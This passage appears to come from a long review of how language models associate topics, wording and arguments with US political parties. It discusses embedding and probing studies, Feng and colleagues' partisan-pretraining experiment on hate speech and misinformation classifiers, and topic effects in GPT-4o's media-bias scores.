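The difference between the two party vectors is a direction in the model's vector space, and passages about climate now lie further towards its Democratic end. Passages about gun rights might move towards the Republican end. In a real model, many layers and millions of different sentences contribute to these shifts, but training pushes the passages in the same way.

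A topic can become linked to a party without appearing beside the party's name. If the same words tend to follow "solar subsidies" and "green jobs", the model must produce a similar hidden state h after each phrase to predict them, so the phrases end up with similar vectors. This reflects what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If one phrase often appears near "Democrats", the other can pick up some of that association.

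*Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) describes a similar process for political framing. American conservatives often present immigrants as criminals, so the words "immigrants" and "criminals" appear close together in text and a model learns to relate them. Because liberals more often present immigrants as victims, the pairing becomes a sign of a conservative author, even in text that mentions no party.

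Next-word prediction also rewards a model for learning each side's arguments, but the topic is an easier clue. A few words are enough to identify the topic, whereas an argument may span several sentences and depend on negation, quotation or irony. A weak model might therefore learn the topic but miss much of the argument, while a stronger one could learn both.

### Topic, wording and position

A model can link at least three features of a text to a party, and it can link features of the same article to different parties.

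| Learned link | What the model picks up | Example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic to party | The subject of the text | Climate change → Democrats | A conservative writes about climate |
| Wording to party | The choice between names for the same thing | "Undocumented workers" → Democrats; "illegal aliens" → Republicans | An author quotes or adopts the other side's term |
| Position to party | What the text argues for | Opposition to a carbon tax → Republicans | An author disagrees with their own party, or reports an argument without endorsing it |

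The topic-to-party link is the topic-party association discussed in earlier sections. A model needs the position-to-party link to identify which party's policies an article supports.

*Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, on American political news and on speeches in Congress. For each of a set of strongly partisan words, the paper examined the ten words with the most similar vectors. In the speeches, 76% of these neighbours were used more often by the same party, but only 35% belonged to the same policy topic. In the news articles, all ten neighbours of "deficit" leaned Republican.

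They then trained a network to split each word's vector into a reference vector, for what the word refers to, and a partisan vector, for its partisan associations. Among the reference vectors, the share of neighbours on the same topic rose from 35% to 53%, and the share from the same party fell from 76% to 59%. Pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax" moved closer together in the reference vectors and further apart in the partisan vectors. Topic and partisanship can therefore be partly separated, even though ordinary training mixes them in one vector.

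These percentages reflect topic as well as wording. Webson and colleagues assigned each word to the party that used it more, so a word like "solar" could count as Democratic simply because Democrats talk more about energy. The matched pairs avoid this problem because both words in a pair refer to the same thing. Measures based on word vectors also have flaws. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tested them on 500,000 news articles and found that the standard measure matched poorly with the stereotypes psychologists have documented on each political side. Better methods matched those stereotypes more closely, but still not fully.

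Political opponents can also use the same word to mean different things. Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Frankly Speaking*, trained separate word vectors on Democratic and Republican newsletters from members of Congress, using 10,420 newsletters in total. By 2024, Democrats used "election" and "integrity" alongside words about access and administration, while Republicans used them alongside "noncitizen voting" and "border security". Both parties mention election integrity about equally often, so the words around the phrase can be much better evidence of the author's party than the phrase itself. However, most election terms differed no more between the parties than other words of similar frequency did.

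*Measuring Issue Ownership using Word Embeddings* (Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren, 2018), a small Swedish study, distinguished talking about an issue from agreeing on it. It compared the language of news sites with that of party platforms, one set of issues at a time. On a scale where 1 means identical usage, the similarity between nativist (anti-immigration) media and Sweden's Left Party was 0.36 on left-wing issues but only 0.05 on nativist issues. A comparison that did not separate the issues would have blurred this difference. The researchers call their results very preliminary. The platform of the nativist Sweden Democrats had only 3,430 words, and right-wing newspapers did not clearly resemble right-wing parties.

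### Ideology in context-dependent vectors

In word2vec, "immigrants" has the same vector in every sentence, but in a modern language model its vector depends on the surrounding text. Hofmann and colleagues used this property to compare how users of different political forums on Reddit wrote about the same subjects between 2013 and 2019. They fed comments to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each year, they took 1,000 political terms and averaged each term's vectors within each forum. They trained a second network to predict from these averages which forums had many users in common.

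The network's AUC averaged 0.698. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connected pair of forums above an unconnected pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers restricted the network to the most useful dimensions, it used 6 to 19 of BERT's 768, and the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.692.

Each comparison is between forums writing about the same term, so a topic's general popularity on one side cannot explain the result. The test terms had not appeared in training, so the network had learned a pattern that applies across topics. That pattern may reflect more than ideology. For example, forums can share users because both discuss British politics, and the words around a term would reflect that too. An AUC of 0.69 is also far from reliable for any single pair.

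### Probing recent models

Researchers now look for political information in large language models with probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression that someone trains on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the activations x just before the statement began and looked for weights θ that minimise

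Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where y is a politician's position on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), calculated from votes in Congress. The second term keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not simply memorise the examples.

They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. The best probe in each model predicted the liberal-to-conservative order of politicians left out of its training data with a rank correlation of about 0.85. The correlation was about 0.15 when the politicians' positions were randomly shuffled. More flexible probes did little or no better, so a single direction captures most of what a probe can recover from an attention head.

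Much of that 0.85 could come from party membership alone, because the two parties' scores hardly overlap in recent Congresses. If the parties are equal in size, a probe that identifies every politician's party correctly but orders the members within each party at random still reaches 0.75. The models probably hold some information about differences within parties, but less than the 0.85 suggests.

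Other results are harder to explain by party membership. Without further training, the probes predicted the political leaning of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, though the models may have known the outlets by reputation. In essays the models wrote on immigration, one probe scored a sentence about immigration's benefits as liberal and one about its problems as conservative. Since the topic was the same, this suggests that the models link positions to parties. But Kim and colleagues offer these sentences as illustrations and did not test the pattern systematically.

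Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models and found correlations of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 and 0.83 for Qwen 2.5. For members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, the correlations were only 0.42 to 0.67. American politicians from the same years still scored at least 0.80, so the age of the data is not the main reason for the gap. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions European members less often. If so, probes work better for people who are written about more, as the co-occurrence account predicts.

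Labelling usually starts from a text rather than a politician's name. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the closest probing study to that situation. It used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to probe the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Probes on the earliest layers could barely separate Republican from Democratic tweets. By the 14th of the model's 32 layers, the AUC had passed 0.92, and it later reached 0.945. The model thus builds up information about party as it processes the text, most of it before the middle of the network.

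Tam then broke the activations into smaller features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each activation from a few components out of a large set. One feature responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. A second responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A third, also among the most heavily weighted, responded to hostile language from either party.

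These features seem to link topics to parties, but they may equally link positions to parties. Republicans who tweet about immigration enforcement usually want more of it, so topic and position coincide in the examples. To separate the two, a researcher would have to test the first feature on Democratic tweets about immigration enforcement and the second on Republican tweets about voting rights.

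The links also vary with the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) told eight models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. It then measured how close thousands of common words were to "liberal" or "conservative" and to "good" or "bad". In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, the two measures were unrelated (r = 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were (r = 0.79).

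The researchers also trained two word2vec models, one on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. The differences between these two models resembled the differences between the personas, with an average correlation of 0.64 across the eight language models. This links a current model's internals to the kind of partisan text it learned from. It also suggests that a model retains the associations of both sides, and that the prompt affects which are active. A model may therefore associate a topic with a party more strongly under one labelling prompt than under another.

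### What probes do not establish

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about party, but not that the model uses that information when it labels a text. For example, Nourji found that probes recovered ideology with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 even when the models' only task was to reverse the letters of a politician's name, which requires no knowledge of politics.

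In Tam's study, Llama 3.1 8B labelled tweets much less accurately than its activations would allow. When asked directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the AUC of 0.945, because accuracy and AUC are different measures and many tweets contain no political clue. But the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart on the probe's scale. If the scores for each party follow a bell curve of equal width, a single cut-off would sort about 83% of tweets correctly. The probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets and the model was given none, so part of the gap reflects what the probe learned rather than information the model failed to use.

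The best way to find out whether a model uses a direction is to change the activations along it and see whether the labels change. Zhang (2025) did this in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* for statements on six policy issues. Pushing Llama 2 leftwards made it label more statements conservative, while the same push made Llama 3.1 label more of them liberal at most settings. The direction can therefore affect labels, but a large artificial push does not show how much the direction matters in normal use.

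Researchers also disagree on whether a single direction is enough. Zhang's 2026 thesis, which extends the method to images, argues that models combine a politician's identity, party and ideology in one shared direction. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that a single direction can confuse different concepts, so they use several. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons that affect a model's position on every topic from neurons that affect only one. If the shared direction mixes topic, wording and position, a probe can predict party very well without showing which of the three it relies on.

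### Combining the topic with the argument

Even a model that uses the topic is not necessarily making a mistake. In an invented set of 400 articles about climate change, 300 are by left-leaning authors and 100 by right-leaning ones. The argument that a carbon tax would destroy jobs appears in 10% of the left-leaning articles and in 40% of the right-leaning ones, four times the rate. That amounts to 30 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning articles, so an article that makes the argument has a 40 in 70 chance, or 57%, of coming from the right.

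In general, the odds after seeing the argument are the odds for the topic multiplied by the ratio for the argument. The table shows how these odds change if a model counts the topic twice or leaves it out.

| Evidence used | Odds, left to right | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Topic once, argument once | 3 × 1 : 1 × 4 = 3 : 4 | 57% right |
| Topic twice, argument once | 3 × 3 × 1 : 1 × 1 × 4 = 9 : 4 | 69% left |
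| Argument only | 1 : 4 | 80% right |

A classifier can accidentally count a topic twice if it treats "climate" and "emissions" as independent clues, since the second word adds little information once the first has appeared. If three such words each favor a left label by 3 to 1 and the text's argument favors a right label by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 27 to 4, or 87% left, and the argument hardly matters. A model trained perfectly to predict text would count each piece of evidence once. Double counting is therefore a flaw in how a model combines evidence, and correcting the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning training text would not necessarily remove it.

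The other two results answer different questions. If someone wants to know which side the author is probably on, the topic is legitimate evidence and 57% is the correct answer. If they want to know which side the argument favours, the model should ignore how many left-leaning authors write about climate and consider only the argument, which points right at 4 to 1. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of how researchers model viewpoints in text, similarly distinguishes ideology from a stance on one issue. It describes ideology as more abstract and stable, and says that methods that infer it from word patterns risk reducing it to word frequency.

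With these numbers, the answer to both questions is "right", and only double counting produces "left". If five in six climate articles came from the left, however, the author would more likely be on the left, at odds of 5 to 4. "Left" would still be the wrong label for the article, because its argument would still favour the right by 4 to 1.

A topic's ratio of left-wing to right-wing authors can be accurate for the web and still mislead a model about the articles it is labelling. A model might learn a ratio of 3 to 1 for climate from the web, then label articles from a newspaper whose climate coverage comes equally from both sides. If an article's wording is four times as likely to come from an author on the right, the chance that its author is on the right is 80%, but a model that keeps the web's ratio will estimate 57%.

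## An experiment that trained the same model on left-wing and right-wing text

In 2023, Feng and colleagues gave copies of one language model extra pretraining on either left-wing or right-wing text, then trained every copy on the same labelling tasks with the same examples. Any difference between the copies' labels therefore had to come from the extra text or from chance. Comparing finished models cannot show that the politics of the data changed their labels, because such models can differ in size, design and training data all at once.

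Feng and colleagues won a Best Paper Award for the study at ACL 2023, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Later work, such as *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), cites it as showing that the politics of pretraining data affects hate speech and misinformation detection. The published figures support a smaller and less consistent effect than such summaries imply.

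### Six corpora and two starting models

The researchers built six corpora, with left, centre and right versions of both news and Reddit posts. They took the news from an existing collection and sorted it by AllSides ratings. For Reddit, they used other researchers' lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. The Reddit "centre" text is non-political rather than politically moderate, because it came from forums unrelated to politics.

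The researchers also ran a hate speech classifier over the corpora and removed the posts it flagged. They did this to avoid creating hateful models and to test whether partisan text that is not openly hateful could still bias a classifier. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the effect of the abusive text that a web corpus may contain.

Feng and colleagues' right-wing Reddit corpus has about 47 million tokens by the published averages, a third more than the 35 million in the left-wing one, although they describe the corpora as similar in size. The Reddit corpora contain about 797,000 left-wing, 952,000 centre and 932,000 right-wing posts, and the right-wing posts are longer on average than the left-wing ones.

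The two starting models were RoBERTa and GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token. RoBERTa learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, and training lowers −log p(hidden word | surrounding text). In a sentence such as "Abortion is a ___", a copy trained on left-wing forums might favour "right", while one trained on right-wing forums might favour "sin".

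Continued pretraining means resuming a model's pretraining on new text. Training made up to 20 passes through the corpora, which took about 48 hours for RoBERTa and 83 hours for GPT-2.

### How far the models' leanings moved

Feng and colleagues used the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire, to see whether the models had picked up the politics of the text they were trained on. The test has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce two scores, each from −10 to 10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score runs from libertarian to authoritarian, which they also describe as liberal to conservative.

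RoBERTa cannot generate a reply, so the researchers had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement". They took its ten most probable words and added up the probabilities of those that express agreement ("agree", "support") and those that express disagreement ("oppose", "reject"). The larger total determined the answer, and a difference above 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement. GPT-2 generated short replies, and the researchers used a second model, based on BART, to determine whether each one agreed with the statement.

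The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The most striking case was RoBERTa, whose social score moved six points on a 20-point scale, from 2.97 to −3.03, after training on left-wing Reddit text. Most of the other shifts were relatively small. For RoBERTa, the reported average change in social score was 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. These averages probably let moves in opposite directions cancel out, because if one of the three Reddit versions moved six points, the average distance moved must be at least two.

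In another comparison, Feng and colleagues split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, and the researchers attribute this to growing polarisation. However, the later Reddit corpora had 558,000 posts each, compared with 238,000 in the earlier left-wing corpus and 375,000 in the earlier right-wing one, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in a separate test, training RoBERTa on more data or for more passes did not push it to the extremes of the political compass.

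### Whether the political compass measures anything stable

Researchers have criticised the compass test more than any other part of the study. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had used it on language models. Ten of those papers pushed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, all ten models they tested often gave replies that the test cannot score. In a sample of such replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

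They then varied the wording of the request. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the statements instead of how it "perceives" them, its economic and social scores moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). This shift of about three points is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020 on the test's own website. Both models in this test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, so their general direction was more stable than their exact position. But on about a third of the 62 statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed when they wrote free text, such as a blog post.

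Feng and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank prompts and free text instead of multiple choice, and tried several wordings, so some of these objections apply less to their study. But Röttger and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was the least stable of the models examined in Feng and colleagues' own checks. RoBERTa's six-point shift is twice the shift that rewording caused in GPT-3.5. The many smaller shifts are no larger than that rewording effect, although other models may be more or less sensitive to wording.

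The test itself also has weaknesses. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, note that its makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements, which include one on astrology and several with loaded wording. As an alternative, they took political questions from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey. For each political side d, they calculate

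B_d = (share of answers agreeing with side d's statements) − (share disagreeing),

and define overall bias as (B_right − B_left)/2, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement from both sides gets 1 on each and zero overall, so the measure does not mistake a habit of agreeing for ideology.

GPT-3.5 agreed with a political compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but also with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's bias compared with the new measure. Still, the two tests ranked eleven models fairly similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones.

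Faulborn and colleagues also tried the BART-based judge on their own models' replies, where it did poorly. Further training on 1,320 labelled replies roughly doubled its macro-F1, to 0.93 on the labels it was most confident about. Feng and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy, but only for the 80 of 110 replies in which people saw a clear position. The judge's unreliability affects GPT-2's scores but not RoBERTa's, which did not use the judge.

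Another difficulty is that almost any further training may change a model's score. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 on four kinds of task, once with political text and once with neutral text. Neutral text produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and the test's two scores, and political text did so in 24. A shift is therefore not evidence that a model has absorbed a political view. The better evidence in the 2023 experiment is that the shifts mostly matched the politics of the corpus. Kamal and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare left-wing with right-wing training text.

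Some researchers still defend the compass as a practical tool. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that forced choices miss much of what a model might write, but argues that the test allows consistent comparison at scale. It also cites evidence that different questionnaires find bias in the same direction. Other researchers are moving away from questionnaires altogether. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures models' positions by how they respond to politicians' real social media posts.

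None of this affects the second half of the experiment, where a model counts as left-wing or right-wing based on the corpus it trained on, regardless of its compass score.

### Small differences in overall accuracy

For the labelling tasks, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left-wing or right-wing text. They used two large hate speech datasets, which share a source but divide the targeted groups differently, and a misinformation dataset based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All five models had the same training examples and settings.

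The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for each of the two labels. Unlike plain accuracy, it is not inflated when a classifier always chooses the more common label. This matters because only about 30% of the posts in the hate speech datasets are hateful.

| Extra pretraining | Hate speech, first dataset | Hate speech, second dataset | Misinformation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
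| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-wing news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right-wing news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

On hate speech, the best and worst partisan versions differ by less than one point of balanced accuracy. On misinformation, the left-wing versions average about two points higher than the right-wing ones, but none of the four beats the original model. Some of the differences from the original are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers made 24 comparisons with it across balanced accuracy and F1, and 12 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

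The experiment lacks a useful control because the researchers did not fine-tune for these tasks the models trained on centre corpora. Without those results, it is hard to tell how much of the drop on misinformation comes from right-wing content and how much from further training on any Reddit posts or news. The table also includes only one model per corpus. Repeating the continued pretraining on the same corpus in a different random order might change the scores by a few tenths of a point, as much as many of the gaps in hate speech detection.

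### Hate speech against different groups

Feng and colleagues give more weight to the results for separate groups. They report that left-wing versions did better on hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ people, while right-wing versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The next table shows average scores for the two left-wing versions and for the two right-wing versions. The published group scores are consistent with plain accuracy. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier found.

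| Group targeted | Accuracy, left-wing | Accuracy, right-wing | Recall, left-wing | Recall, right-wing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Muslims | 89.9 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| LGBTQ people | 90.1 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Jews | 89.7 | 89.4 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Asian people | 91.1 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Latino people | 91.2 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Women | 87.1 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
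| Christians | 87.7 | 88.6 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| Men | 85.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| White people | 85.7 | 86.6 | 74.1 | 72.8 |

The accuracy columns mostly fit the stated pattern, but with gaps of at most 1.6 points. The exception is posts about men, where the version trained on right-wing news was the most accurate of the four (86.9) and the one trained on right-wing Reddit was the least (83.7). This is the largest gap between any two versions for any group. Since both versions are right-wing, the kind of source, or some accident of training, evidently mattered more here than politics.

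The version trained on right-wing Reddit had the highest recall for hateful posts against Black people, Muslims, Jews and women, meaning it found the largest share of them. Its accuracy on posts about Black people was lower because it also flagged more harmless posts.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about Black people, of which 300 are hateful. At the published rates, the version trained on left-wing news would catch 254 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 54 harmless ones. The version trained on right-wing Reddit would catch 262 and wrongly flag 81. The left-wing version makes fewer mistakes overall, but the right-wing version leaves less hate online. Which is fairer to Black users depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, especially if Black users wrote some of the wrongly flagged posts.

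A classifier's balance between the two kinds of mistake also depends on its threshold, the probability of hate above which it flags a post. Raising the threshold would lower recall and usually improve precision. Some of the differences between the versions might therefore disappear if each version's threshold were set to flag the same share of posts. Ruling this out would require a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUC.

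The clearest difference between the left-wing and right-wing versions is in detecting hate speech against Christians. Of 355 hateful posts about Christians, the left-wing versions each found 263, and the right-wing versions found 290 and 282. The right-wing versions may have read more about Christians, since Ceron and colleagues found Christianity to be mainly a right-wing topic in web text, and so may recognise more of the ways people insult them. The difference could also come from sympathy for Christians in the right-wing corpora. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the left-wing and right-wing corpora differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as opinion.

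### Misinformation from different outlets

The reported pattern was reversed for misinformation, with classifiers stricter on claims from the opposing side's media and more lenient on claims from their own side's. One item in the dataset quotes Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, Michigan. Its reference label is "false", and the original RoBERTa and both right-wing versions agreed, but both left-wing versions labelled it true. The right-wing versions, but not the left-wing ones, mislabelled a claim about record crime that quotes Donald Trump.

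Feng and colleagues report accuracy for ten outlets. On average, the right-wing versions did better on four of the five left-leaning outlets (all but NPR), and the left-wing versions did better on four of the five right-leaning ones (all but Breitbart). If a coin toss decided which versions did better on each outlet, eight or more of the ten would fit this pattern about 5% of the time.

However, the groups are very small. National Review's scores of 96.30 and 92.59 match 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27, so the two versions differ by one correct answer. The percentages for all ten outlets match whole-number counts, so the counts can be reconstructed and added up.

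| Outlets | Items | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HuffPost, New York Times, CNN, NPR, Guardian | 607 | 531 | 524 | 538 | 537 |
| Fox News, Washington Examiner, Breitbart, Washington Times, National Review | 222 | 203 | 199 | 195 | 201 |

A right-wing version correctly labeled on average ten more of the 607 items from left-leaning outlets than a left-wing version did. A left-wing version did better on the 222 items from right-leaning outlets, with three more correct. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the second is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The best and worst of the four versions on Breitbart items were both left-wing, with 42 and 37 correct out of 46.

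Accuracy also cannot show that a classifier is strict, because a strict classifier catches more false claims but wrongly rejects more true ones, and accuracy combines the two. The ten outlets cover only 829 of the 5,911 test items, and the right-wing versions do slightly better on these overall. The left-wing versions' two-point advantage on the full test must therefore come from the other 5,082 items, which the analysis by outlet leaves out.

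### Combining models from both sides

Feng and colleagues suggest two ways to use these differences. One is a partisan ensemble, which combines the four partisan versions into a single classifier. The ensemble did better than any single version.

| Balanced accuracy | Average single version | Best single version | All four combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.58 | 88.78 | 90.21 |
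| Hate speech, second dataset | 89.83 | 90.19 | 91.84 |
| Misinformation | 87.24 | 88.61 | 90.88 |

The original RoBERTa scored 88.80 on misinformation, higher than any partisan version, so the gain over simply leaving the model alone is 2.1 points.

They attribute the improvement to the range of political perspectives, but combining classifiers usually helps when their mistakes differ. If three classifiers are each right 88% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 96% of the time, since 0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96. Real classifiers share many mistakes and gain much less, but even a little independence could produce a two-point gain. Combining four copies of the original RoBERTa, fine-tuned with different random starting points, would probably help too.

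The study does not include that comparison. An even better test would be to mix the left-wing and right-wing text, divide it at random into four corpora and train a model on each. If the partisan ensemble still did better than an ensemble of these models, political diversity would be the likely reason. The researchers also don't report the partisan ensemble's results by group or outlet, so it may make fewer mistakes overall but still distribute them as unevenly as before.

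Their other proposal, strategic pretraining, is to choose extra text that suits the task. To detect hate speech from white supremacists, for example, developers could continue pretraining on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. Feng and colleagues did not test this. They argue for it partly by saying that right-wing text makes a model better at spotting errors in New York Times items, but each right-wing version got 137 of those 158 items right, one more than the version trained on left-wing news.

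### What the experiment implies for current models

The experiment is strong evidence that partisan text can change the labels a fine-tuned classifier assigns, because little else differed between the versions. It is weaker evidence of how much the bias in ordinary pretraining data matters. Feng and colleagues trained each version on additional text from one side only, whereas Ceron and colleagues found about two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in ordinary corpora, along with a great deal of non-political text. The partisan text also came last, after the model had been trained on its original corpus. The effect might be weaker in a model trained on text from both sides throughout pretraining. But the extra corpora were small, and a full pretraining run exposes a model to biased text for much longer, so the effect could also be stronger.

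Fine-tuning could also have hidden part of the effect, because all versions learned each task from the same tens of thousands of labelled examples, which would tend to make them more alike. Zero-shot classification skips this step, so what a model retains from pretraining might matter more. But zero-shot models have usually gone through post-training, which could either reduce the differences or add new ones. The 2023 experiment had no comparable stage. It also didn't include leaning or stance labels, so it cannot show whether a model trained on left-wing text would be more likely to label the carbon tax article "left".

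Older models like RoBERTa are still useful as classifiers. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared them with zero-shot language models at classifying how 900 Reddit comments responded to false claims about health, immigration and the environment. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, and the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. Evidence about RoBERTa is still relevant to some systems in use today, though not to the large models that now label text from instructions alone.

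Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment, from partisan pretraining text to labels, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have repeated the first half, shifting a model's politics through training, on models newer than RoBERTa. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a LeftWingGPT and a RightWingGPT. He trained the left-wing version on 7.6 million tokens from magazines such as The Atlantic, left-wing books and computer-written answers to political questions. The two models moved in opposite directions on four political tests, but this is much easier to achieve when the training includes answers to political questions than with raw text alone. *PoliTune* (2024) also used example answers to steer models towards a chosen ideology.

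*Modular Pluralism* (2024) trained versions of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on the original six corpora. These versions wrote comments from different perspectives, which a larger model then used to predict how various groups of Americans would answer survey questions. For groups defined by political party, the comments raised the accuracy of the post-trained Llama 2 13B from 45.1% to 54.1%. The newer models evidently learned something useful from the partisan text, but the study did not involve hate speech or misinformation labels.

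Researchers can also give a model a political side by changing its prompt, which takes less computing than training it. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave six models the compass test under 200,000 invented personas, then used the most extreme personas to label the same potentially harmful content. The models were more likely to call content harmful under some ideologies than others. A political perspective can therefore affect such labels in newer models, but here it came from the prompt, and the training data stayed the same. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how post-training, a later stage, changes whose claims AI fact-checkers accept.

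Some observational evidence from recent models does point to pretraining. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* measured how well ten models predict political texts in 37 languages. It used perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) for a text of T tokens, which is higher for less predictable texts. Texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than those from social-democratic parties, and perplexity also correlated with the quality of the models' translations. Results for base and post-trained versions were highly correlated, which suggests that the difference arises mainly in pretraining. However, the downstream task was translation rather than labelling, and party texts may differ in predictability because of style or subject as well as politics.

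## When the topic of an article decides its political label

A probe can find information about party in a model without showing that the model uses it to label text. *Media Bias Detector* offers more direct evidence from a tool that has GPT-4o explain each score. The tool's developers found from these explanations that the model drew on associations from its training data as well as on the article, linking climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued.

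The developers give no figures for how often this happened or how far it moved the scores. The model writes its explanation before the score, so a remark about the topic could influence the score, but it could also be a plausible reason for a score the model would have given anyway. The finding is also about a model from 2024. Haider and colleagues, who describe the system in more detail, did not test models from other developers.

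Scores based on topic can fit the project's broad definition of lean, but some scores only appear to be based on topic. Haider and colleagues note that GPT-4o tends to score articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic, even when the articles neither endorse nor criticise a party. Support for these movements is more common among Democrats, so GPT-4o could reach that score from an article's argument alone.

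### How people checked the scores

Three doctoral students in communication checked GPT-4o's work on 50 articles. They read each article, then the model's explanation and score, and rated how far they agreed. On average, they agreed with its explanation of an article's political lean in 73% of cases and somewhat agreed in another 13%. One student said the model had assigned a lean to some articles unrelated to politics.

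This check was unlikely to reveal a topic effect. A student who reads that an article reflects Democratic concerns because it covers climate change may well find that explanation reasonable, particularly under the project's definition. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the model's answer first can anchor a rater's judgement. They accept the risk because dashboard users see the answer too, and because several scores may be reasonable for the same article.

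The sample probably made agreement easier as well. The researchers divided the scale from −5 to 5 into five bands and chose ten articles from each, so 20 of the 50 scored 4 or 5 in either direction. Strongly partisan articles are easier to judge than ordinary news reports, and they make up a smaller share of most front pages.

### Comparing outlets on the same event

The developers of the Media Bias Detector accept that GPT-4o's biases may affect individual scores. They place more trust in the differences between scores for articles on the same event. Suppose each score is the sum of an argument effect A and a topic effect T. For two articles on the same topic, the difference is

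(A₁ + T) − (A₂ + T) = A₁ − A₂,

and the topic effect cancels. If two outlets' articles on a climate bill deserve −2 and 2, and the topic moves both scores one point towards the Democrats, GPT-4o gives −3 and 1. Both scores are wrong, but the gap of four points is right.

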